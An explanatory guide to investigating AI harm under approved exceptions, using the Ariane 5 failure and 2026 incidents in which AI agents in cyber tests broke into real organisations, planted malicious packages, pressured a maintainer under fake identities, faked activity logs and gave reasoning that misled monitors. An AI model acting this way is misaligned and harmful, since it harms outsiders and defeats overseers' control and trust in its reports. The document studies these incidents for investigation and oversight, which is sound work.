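# Investigating AI harm when every rule was followed, including an approved exception

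## Approved exceptions, and how harm can follow when nothing breaks

A sanctioned exception is an approved departure from a rule or safeguard, such as a waiver, an exemption, or an entry on an allowlist (a list of users or programs that a block does not apply to). For example, a company may switch off an AI model's content filter so that testers can see what the model does without it, or an agency may block a chatbot for its staff but let a few of them use it. Usually no harm follows, but occasionally it does, and investigators then find that every machine worked as designed and everyone had permission.

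Safety researchers know from spaceflight and chemical plants that accidents can happen when nothing breaks. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply that research to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC* and point out that "many accidents happen even when everything in a system works as intended". Exceptions can also accumulate. According to Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, the Space Shuttle had over 3,000 waivers at any one time for the more than 4,000 components in its most critical classes. So an investigator learns little from the mere existence of a waiver and has to look at its details.

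### The parts of an exception

A complete exception has six parts: the rule it suspends, the people or systems it covers, the conditions under which it applies, the approver, the compensating safeguard and the expiry date. The compensating safeguard is supposed to cover the risk the exception creates, such as a human check on the output of a model whose filter is off.

The US government's rules for its own AI show how approved exceptions work. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ordered agencies to apply minimum practices, including testing before deployment, to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), by Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, gives agencies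 model wording for such a waiver in hiring.

| Part | In a federal AI waiver |
|---|---|
| Rule suspended | One or more named minimum practices |
| People or systems covered | One specific AI application or component |
| Conditions | A written finding that following the practice would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations; a fresh assessment if the tool or its setting changes |
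| Approver | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision |
| Compensating safeguard | Left open by OMB; Kupor suggests human review, audit logs or performance monitoring |
| Expiry date | Yearly certification under OMB's rules; a stated duration in Kupor's wording |

OMB's waiver provisions don't require a compensating safeguard or an end date, so a waiver can leave these two of its six parts blank and still comply fully with OMB's rules. Kupor's wording includes both, but agencies don't have to use it.

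An exception that leaves out details such as its scope is harder to investigate later. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, blocks ChatGPT by default. In January 2026 Politico reported that its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA replied, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*, that Gottumukkala had used the tool under "an authorized temporary exception granted to some employees", and that the use was "short-term and limited". Grassley (2026), writing as chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the agency for the basis of the approval, the approved scope and, separately, the actual scope. Investigators need to know the approved scope to tell which uploads the exception permitted.

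### Violations, workarounds and malfunctions

A violation is a departure from a rule without permission. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring their high-impact AI into line with OMB's practices or stop using it. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the Environmental Protection Agency still had one deployed high-impact use that didn't meet the requirements after that date. FedScoop mentions no waiver, and if there was none, the agency was in violation. The Department of Energy, by contrast, had a sanctioned exception, because its chief AI officer waived the independent review of a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory and reported the waiver to OMB.

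An informal workaround is a habit people fall into to get work done, without asking anyone and often without thinking of it as breaking a rule. Kupor warns of officials who are supposed to review an applicant's file before accepting an AI system's recommendation, but approve the recommendation without looking at the file. Such a workaround is harder to spot than an open violation because the review still exists on paper.

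A part malfunctions when it does not do what its specification requires. For example, one of Kupor's conditions for AI résumé screening is that the output identify the documents behind each determination. A tool that identified the wrong documents because of a bug would be malfunctioning, regardless of any approval.

In a *pure case*, every part worked as specified and every person followed policy. In a *mixed case*, an exception worked as specified but something else also failed. For example, an agency may properly waive a test, but the reviewers meant to compensate for the missing test have started approving everything without checking it. The difference matters because an investigator of a mixed case may blame the obvious failure and overlook the exception.

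### Why reliable parts can still do harm

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson defines reliability as the probability that a part will behave as specified, over time and under given conditions. An engineer can measure that by testing a single valve on a bench, but whether the valve is safe depends on what it is connected to.

Leveson retells an accident at a chemical reactor in England. The programmers had instructions that, if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. One day a signal of low oil in a gearbox came in just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and held the water at its low rate. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. A more reliable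 computer would have done exactly the same thing. (Leveson calls this a system accident, borrowing Charles Perrow's term, though Perrow, as Dulac and colleagues note, concentrated on accidents that start from failures.)

Kroll and colleagues describe a model for allocating care to high-risk patients that used each patient's healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs. The developers had explicitly worried about bias, but they chose the wrong quantity to calculate. Kroll and colleagues do not attribute the problem to a faulty calculation.

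In a later column in Communications of the ACM, Leveson reports having seen hundreds of software-related accidents over 40 years, none of which came from bad implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. This is one expert's experience, and few requirements would count as "complete" after an accident, since almost any accident exposes something they left out. Still, it's a strong reason to read the specification as critically as the logs.

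ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), numbered ISO 21448, covers hazards that can arise in cars even when no component has a fault in the sense of the older ISO 26262 series. The older series covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and assumes that the intended function is itself safe. ISO 21448 instead addresses "functional insufficiencies", where the specification is inadequate or the system performs too poorly in some situations on the road. A car's software may misread its surroundings in unusual conditions, or a driver may believe that an automated function is on when it is off. ISO regards these causes as particularly relevant to machine learning.

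ISO concedes that one could call such insufficiencies systematic faults, but it treats them separately because they need different remedies. The standard covers vehicles in series production and excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, so it can't be expected to settle a dispute about a waiver. But investigators of AI harm can still report an inadequate specification as a finding in its own right, without having to show that a part broke.

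### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds into the flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The heads of the European and French space agencies immediately set up an independent Ariane 501 Inquiry Board (ESA, *Ariane 501*, 1996). Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), is still among the clearest accounts of an approved gap in protection.

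Two units with identical hardware and software measured the rocket's attitude and movement, one active and the other on standby as a backup. Their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4, an earlier rocket on which this problem had never appeared.

At several points the software converted a number from a 64-bit floating-point format into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. A larger value produces an error. The programmers could add code to guard against this, but that code takes computing time, and the project had capped the workload of the unit's computer at 80%. So engineers analysed the conversions and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected because they reasoned that those three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. One of the three was the horizontal bias, a value related to the rocket's horizontal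 velocity.

Project partners at several contractual levels jointly decided to leave the variables unprotected. They also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements, although Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

The calculation that overflowed was part of the alignment function, which gives meaningful results only while the rocket stands on the pad. On Ariane 4, engineers let it run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, the crew could restart without a new alignment of 45 minutes or more. This helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it "for commonality reasons". The Board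 presumed that people thought it unwise to change software that worked well. As a result, the function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

About 37 seconds into the sequence, the horizontal bias exceeded its limit in the backup unit. For any error of this kind, the specification required the unit to signal the failure, store the circumstances in memory and shut down its processor, and the backup unit did so. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit did the same for the same reason. The rocket's main computer processed the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred. Aerodynamic forces broke up the rocket, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

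The partners had exempted three variables from overflow protection. The exemption was valid only for a flight path like Ariane 4's, but nobody had written that condition into the requirements. It had no expiry date, so the move to a new rocket did not trigger a review. The only safeguard was the backup unit, which the designers had intended for random hardware faults, where one unit fails and the other keeps working. It could not protect against an error in software that both units shared.

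A second approved departure concerned testing. The project had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations, but in 1992 it decided to simulate them instead, partly because the units should count as fully qualified on their own. The Board accepted the technical arguments for this decision and noted that including every part in every test was preferable but not mandatory. It also found that simulations with the real units could have detected the problem.

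Leveson classes Flight 501 among the accidents in which the components satisfied their requirements. The Board similarly said that the unit's supplier "was only following the specification given to it", but it attributed the loss to "specification and design errors" in the unit's software. These findings are consistent, because a part can work as specified when the specification is wrong. Whether this was a pure case of harm with every rule followed is more debatable, since the Board also called the review process a contributory factor. But the Board did not name a rule that the reviewers had broken, so the case for calling it pure seems stronger.

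### Where the search tends to stop

An investigator can always trace a chain of events one step further back, so where to stop is a choice. Leveson argues that when investigators aim to assign blame, they often stop at the first suitable person or thing. Leveson analyzed aerospace accidents involving software and found that most of the official reports stopped after assigning blame, usually to the operators.

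An approved exception makes it even easier to end an investigation too early. The investigator tests the parts and finds no faults, then looks for misconduct and finds that someone authorised what happened. The investigator then records "worked as intended" as if that explained the harm. To get further, the investigator has to ask why that was the intention. Methods such as CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) are used to examine this kind of question, including why an organisation's controls failed to prevent a loss.

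The Ariane investigators had evidence that others may lack. They recovered both units from the debris and learned the exact circumstances of the shutdown from the memory readouts. But they found no justification in the source code for leaving the three variables unprotected. The partners had agreed on the assumption, but the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board judged that outside reviewers were unlikely to notice it among so much project documentation.

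## Checking whether everything really worked as specified

Organisations often claim that "everything worked as specified" before anyone has checked all the parts and people that claim covers. Investigators also often make the opposite mistake of stopping once they find one broken part. In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic attributed three break-ins by its Claude models mainly to a badly configured test environment. By September it had found a fourth break-in and concluded that the models' own conduct was a second failure.

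### Four steps and a table

1. List every component, person and policy that could have prevented the event or changed its course. Include the exception, its compensating safeguard and any protection that was off at the time, which is easy to forget because it left no log.
2. For each entry, write down what the design or the rules required, citing the document and the version in force on the day. If there is no written requirement, write "none found" and don't supply one.
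3. Compare each requirement with the records.
4. Label the case.

It's best to finish the second step before opening the logs, because people who know the outcome may remember requirements that nobody wrote. An empty cell can be the main finding. In a table for Ariane 5, for example, the row for the three unprotected variables would have listed no conditions.

In the third step, an investigator should prefer independent records to those a part or person produced about itself. A network log is better evidence that a test environment was offline than a plan that describes it as offline. It also helps to distinguish evidence that something worked from a lack of evidence that it failed.

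| Entry | Requirement | What the records show | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exception | Approved scope, conditions and expiry date | Actual scope and dates of use | Yes, no or unclear |
| The compensating safeguard | The risk it had to cover, and how | Whether it was running and what it caught | |
| Each other component | Its specification | Logs, configuration files, test results | |
| Each person | Duties and limits of authority | Decisions, messages, approvals | |
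| Each policy | Who had to apply it, and when | Whether they did | |

In a pure case every row matches, and in a mixed case the exception's row matches but some other row does not. In a *hidden violation*, people relied on an exception that nobody had approved, that had expired or that did not cover what they did. In a *hidden malfunction*, a part failed without anyone noticing and would have done the same harm without the exception. Senator Grassley asked CISA separately for the approved scope and the actual scope of its ChatGPT exception, which correspond to two cells of this table.

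### The UK AI Security Institute's test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for AI agents to break into. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it carried out 122 runs across seven models. In each run, an agent worked on its own over many steps to solve a security challenge.

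There were two approved exceptions. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity, which it is allowed to do as a trusted testing partner.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, an anonymity network. Within about an hour, they stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test, in 10 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it.

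From what AISI has published, the table would look like this:

| Entry | Requirement | What the records show | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access (exception) | On, so that agents could download tools | On; some agents also used it to target real people | Yes |
| Cyber classifiers (exception) | Off, to measure the models' full ability | Off | Yes |
| Sandbox | Keep agents away from AISI's other systems | No agent tried to break out | Yes |
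| Task prompts | Describe a challenge that agents could solve within scope | Misconfigured in a number of runs | No |
| Rules for using the internet | None found | No instruction about internet use or social engineering | Nothing to compare |
| Monitoring | General security monitoring, with nothing built to watch a run live | An alert on 28 July, three days after the conduct began | Yes |
| Review of the decision to allow internet access | None found | AISI says it revisited the decision too slowly | Nothing to compare |
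| Security staff | Respond to alerts | All runs over within about an hour | Yes |
| The models | Solve the challenge within scope | 19 actions beyond scope | Disputed |

The clearest mismatch is in the prompts. AISI says that in a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a blog post by the company Chaos Labs, adds that the configuration wrongly put the intended entry point out of bounds.

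The missing internet rules are harder to judge. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) quotes AISI's technical report on why there were none: "The need for such clarification was not clear in advance". AISI says this was partly because the developers had trained these models against a constitution or model specification, a written statement of how a model should behave. So AISI seems to have relied on this training as a compensating safeguard for the open connection, though it doesn't use that term. An investigator would want to check whether anyone recorded that decision before the test, and where.

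AISI does not report that anyone broke a rule, but an investigator would also need to rule out a hidden violation. AISI describes open internet access as standard in its cyber testing. It also says that it already uses fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and that its sandboxing guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the design of the evaluation. These statements can all be true, but if any of the guidance was binding in July, the open connection needed an approval that an investigator could find.

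### Who did what, and how close it came

Of the 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. Both of Sol's actions occurred in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in their 44 combined runs.

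These rates are unreliable because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, and later agents found and used them. According to OpenAI, as reported in CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*, Sol reused access tokens that another agent had left behind. Without the other agent, Sol's count might have been zero.

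AISI attributes the conduct to a combination of factors. The agents kept searching for a way through a hard task, and the misconfigured prompts made it harder. They had open internet access, and nobody was monitoring them live. AISI had judged that risk acceptable for earlier generations of models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also had not told the agents to stay off the wider internet or to avoid social engineering. *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, counts five possible factors in the longer technical report, and its examples include the disabled safeguards.

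AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, which makes the event a near miss. The protection came from people outside AISI's control. A human reviewer refused the malicious code, and according to SC Media, Sinan Can Demir had spotted the malware and warned the maintainer. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. The finding of no harm also relies on a fairly narrow definition of harm. AISI says some actions had limited real-world effects, and strangers had to deal with an agent that was trying to deceive them.

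The misconfigured prompts make this a mixed case, at least for the runs they affected. But AISI adds that the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. For those runs, the label depends on the last row of the table, which covers the models. Anthropic had already had to fill in that row for its own incidents.

### Anthropic's explanation in July

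Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model broke into real organisations. Anthropic found them in six of the 141,006 test runs it searched. It began the search after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models.

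All three happened in an environment built by an outside partner, Irregular. The models had to find a hidden piece of data belonging to a fictional target. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, and it set no limits on where they could look. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have internet access.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system but stopped after writing in its reasoning that the company was real.

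Anthropic had approved one exception, which was to run the models without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its released products. It wrote that this "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Containment was therefore the compensating safeguard, and it failed, so only part of the arrangement worked as specified.

After finding that failure, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a test.) It argued that models told they were offline could, "arguably reasonably", mistake real systems for simulated ones. Its evidence for what the models believed was largely their chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes between actions.

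### The correction in September

Anthropic (2026) published a longer assessment in September. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, and one of them recorded a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work because of another misconfiguration, this time in Anthropic's own harness. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also broke into an outside party's machine. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

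In its new assessment, Anthropic still considered the configuration error the proximate cause but also identified a failure in the models. It found *biased reasoning*, meaning that the models interpreted evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions, and *recklessness*, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It studied the first three incidents in depth and made only a preliminary assessment of the fourth.

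Much of the evidence came from resampling experiments. The researchers cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, let the model continue many times, and counted how often it took the harmful step. If a model attacks only because it takes its environment for a simulation, signs that the environment is real should make it attack less.

Clearer signs of a real network mostly did not change what Mythos 5 did. When the model was about to commit to the malicious package, these signs raised the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at around 45%. The model dropped its original route only when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package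 in 22% of continuations.

Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. It already described the company as real in its reasoning, and a business registration record did not change its conduct. A banner on the company's system saying access was not permitted cut the rate of action against the company from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions involved only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the rate to zero.

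The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring. In July Anthropic had cited it as a reason for cautious optimism. When the researchers replayed the transcript from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

### Why a model's stated belief is weak evidence

Anthropic relied on the models' descriptions of their own situation for its July account. It now says it "should have avoided making such strong claims" on that basis alone.

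In one test, the researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding transcript. The copies classed 79% of them as signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1% of its actions. The evidence was the same, so the difference must have come from the context, including everything the model had already done.

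The answers also varied with the supposed audience. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers when the researchers interrupted the transcript to ask about it, and in 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

The reasoning text can mislead both an investigator who relies on it and an automated monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, a model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left just the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

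None of this proves that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, and its attempts to read the model's internal activity gave only weak hints. The resampling is also limited, because an edited transcript still contains the model's earlier misconduct, which the model may simply continue. Anthropic's researchers still trust the reasoning text and answers to questions more than their other methods, because they have the most experience interpreting those two. In the investigator's table, a model's statement can therefore go under "what the records show" as a record of what the model wrote, but it can't settle why the model acted.

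Anthropic also built a simulated version of the scenario, with an impossible task and a realistic but fake internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

The absolute numbers are probably too high, since the AI system that ran the simulation was trying to provoke misconduct. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. The comparison with Mythos 5 is more informative, but it doesn't show steady progress, because the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, lower than the two new models. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the exact order, though. OpenAI's models may even have become worse in this respect, since AISI reported in September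 that GPT-6 Astra attempts unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that all four incidents happened in environments from the same partner, and calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain "rather than four independent model failures". That is a fair point about where to start repairs, because Anthropic itself believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment. But a shared cause doesn't clear the models. The number of rows marked "no" changed between July and September, but the case was mixed in both months.

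### Whether the model counts as a part that failed

In the remaining AISI runs, the prompt was correct. If the models did nothing their instructions forbade, these runs look like a pure case of harm without rule-breaking. The security expert Bruce Schneier read the prompt that AISI published and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. He later told Inside AI Policy that the conduct was "definitely beyond the scope of the assignment" but violated no explicit prohibition. In *Incident Report* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets.

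One reason to take this side is practical. An investigator who records "the model misbehaved" may treat the model as the culprit and stop there. The other reason is logical. If harmful conduct counts as a component failure simply because it was harmful, there can be no pure case of harm without component failure. By that standard, the computer at Leveson's chemical reactor would have malfunctioned by holding the cooling water steady, although its programmers had asked for exactly that.

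The resampling results give this view some support, since Opus 4.7 stopped completely when it had an explicit prohibition. They also show that an instruction's effect can weaken within a few turns. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. The incident run lasted almost 1,900 actions, so a better prompt at the start might have lost its effect long before the end.

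The case for calling it a component failure is that the prompt was not the models' only specification. Their developers have also written down how the models should behave in general, and AISI was relying on that. *SpecEval* (2025) tests whether models adhere to their developers' specifications, so we can compare a model's conduct with a written standard without asking whether the outcome was bad. Similarly, we would not excuse a human security tester for deceiving strangers just because the contract didn't mention deception.

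One model also accounted for nine of the ten runs, which would be odd if the set-up explained everything. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a weaker model might behave well only because it lacks the skill to do anything else.

General specifications also have a weakness, because someone has to interpret them. *SpecEval* leaves the verdict to a judge model, which in its main tests is the developer's own model. Interpretation is especially hard in cyber tests, where the task is to attack something and, as Schneier notes, deception is an ordinary part of security work. A developer's general rule against deception might or might not apply to a target that appears to belong to the exercise.

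The most workable answer is to list two requirements for the model in the table, one from the prompt and one from the developer's specification, and to mark a failure only if the model's conduct contradicts a passage written before the event. If the investigator can quote a passage against deceiving outsiders, the case is mixed even if AISI's prompt was correct. If there is no such passage, the investigator enters "none found", and the gap in the specification becomes the finding. A mixed case seems more likely for the fake identities, which were aimed at real people, than for an agent's mere use of the open internet, which AISI had allowed.

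Investigators who mark the model as failed would still have more to examine, because the failure can lead back to another approved decision. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, and only one was trained on tasks designed to teach it appropriate boundaries, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. The version without that training scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the variation Anthropic had seen before. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the training was a mistake, made on imperfect information.

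## Deciding whether the event must be reported

A developer may have to report an event before anyone knows whether the case is pure or mixed. One of OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that OpenAI later apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished.

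Legal deadlines usually start when the developer discovers the event, which can be long after it happened. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. An exception can delay discovery further if it switches off monitoring as well as filters, as in Anthropic's cyber evaluations.

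An investigator should write down when the event happened, when someone first noticed it and when someone first had reason to think it was reportable. The first report can be incomplete, which Article 73 of the EU's AI Act explicitly allows. The report should mention that a safeguard was off and that this had been approved, but it's better to leave out words like "malfunction" until there is evidence for them.

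### What counts as an incident

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that AI incidents had no consensus definition as of July 2025. Its working definition covers events that caused real-world harm and events that could have but didn't, whatever the cause, so it includes harm from an approved exception. Most official definitions are narrower.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or damage to property. If an event could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't, the OECD calls it a hazard. The definition doesn't require anyone to report an incident.

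The EU's AI Act does. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

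Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most powerful ones, to report them to the EU's AI Office. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, so an investigator should check which duties applied on the day of the incident.

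California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The statute lists four kinds. Two involve death or bodily injury, caused either by loss of control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

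According to Fischer and Presta, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law both take effect at the start of 2027 and use essentially the same definition.

| Definition | Harm without malfunction or violation | Near misses | Internal tests | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, AI incident | Counts | No; classed as hazards | Count if they cause a listed harm | None |
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 73 | Counts if serious | No | Mostly not, except tests in real-world conditions | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
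| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Counts if serious | No | Unsettled | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | Counts if it fits one of the harm categories | No, apart from some deception of the developer | Count, except for deception in tests designed to elicit it | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours |

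An organisation therefore can't rule out reporting an event just because nothing malfunctioned or because the decisions behind it were approved internally. For example, a manager may waive a bias test as company policy allows, and the hiring tool may still infringe people's fundamental rights under EU law.

In practice, the severity of the harm usually determines whether an event must be reported. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the American state laws.

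In Europe, it's unclear whether OpenAI had to report that its models broke into Hugging Face, since the break-in didn't obviously cause any of the harms in Article 3(49). The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. OpenAI did notify the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Developers who have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice should also check its deadlines, which include five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

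### Why California did not require a report from OpenAI

OpenAI had switched off its models' cyber filters for the internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

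KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives as a further reason that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This reading seems too broad. The exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception, while OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

This matters because in late August the research nonprofit METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks at least somewhat like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. OpenAI could reply that the conduct didn't show a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is a matter of judgement. Snow's answer was probably right given the facts known on 10 August, but it is less certain given those known by the end of the month. An investigator who decides that an event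 isn't reportable should record which facts the decision depends on and review it when they change.

California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. So even if an internal test falls below the incident threshold, the developer may have to send the state a summary of a risk assessment that covers it.

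An event below the reporting threshold can still lead to a lawsuit. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack and blamed a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

### Federal requests and definitions

No US federal law clearly requires developers to report breakouts, but in October 2026 the White House began demanding it. One of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the incident prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on advanced AI. The task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately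 and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It then put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a reporting process.

The day after the task force's first formal meeting, three federal agencies published NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (NIST is the US standards institute, and "super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) Its ten practices are voluntary, and the last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

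It defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's oversight or the limits the operator set on the task. These limits may be "explicit or implicit". The event counts even if it happens during an evaluation and affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

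This definition works well for a test like AISI's. Experts disagree about whether the agents broke a rule in the runs with correct prompts, but if implicit limits count, AISI could report those runs without settling that dispute.

The definition of a control incident works less well for other sanctioned exceptions. It requires the action to be "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. If an operator gets approval to switch off a filter and then instructs an agent to do something that turns out to be harmful, there is no control incident. The health-care model that used patients' costs as a stand-in for illness would also fall outside the definition, since it calculated exactly what its developers asked for.

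The older federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which NIST quotes in a footnote, has a similar gap. It covers events that jeopardise information "without lawful authority" or violate laws or security policies, and events that threaten to do either. If the exception at CISA covered its acting director's uploads to ChatGPT, they arguably weren't an incident under this definition. Without the exception, the same uploads probably would have been.

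The agencies may still revise their guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, lists an update of its cybersecurity incident guidelines as future work. The bulletin attributes the harms at issue to "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". None of these terms quite describes an exception that did what its approvers intended.

### Should near misses and internal tests be reportable?

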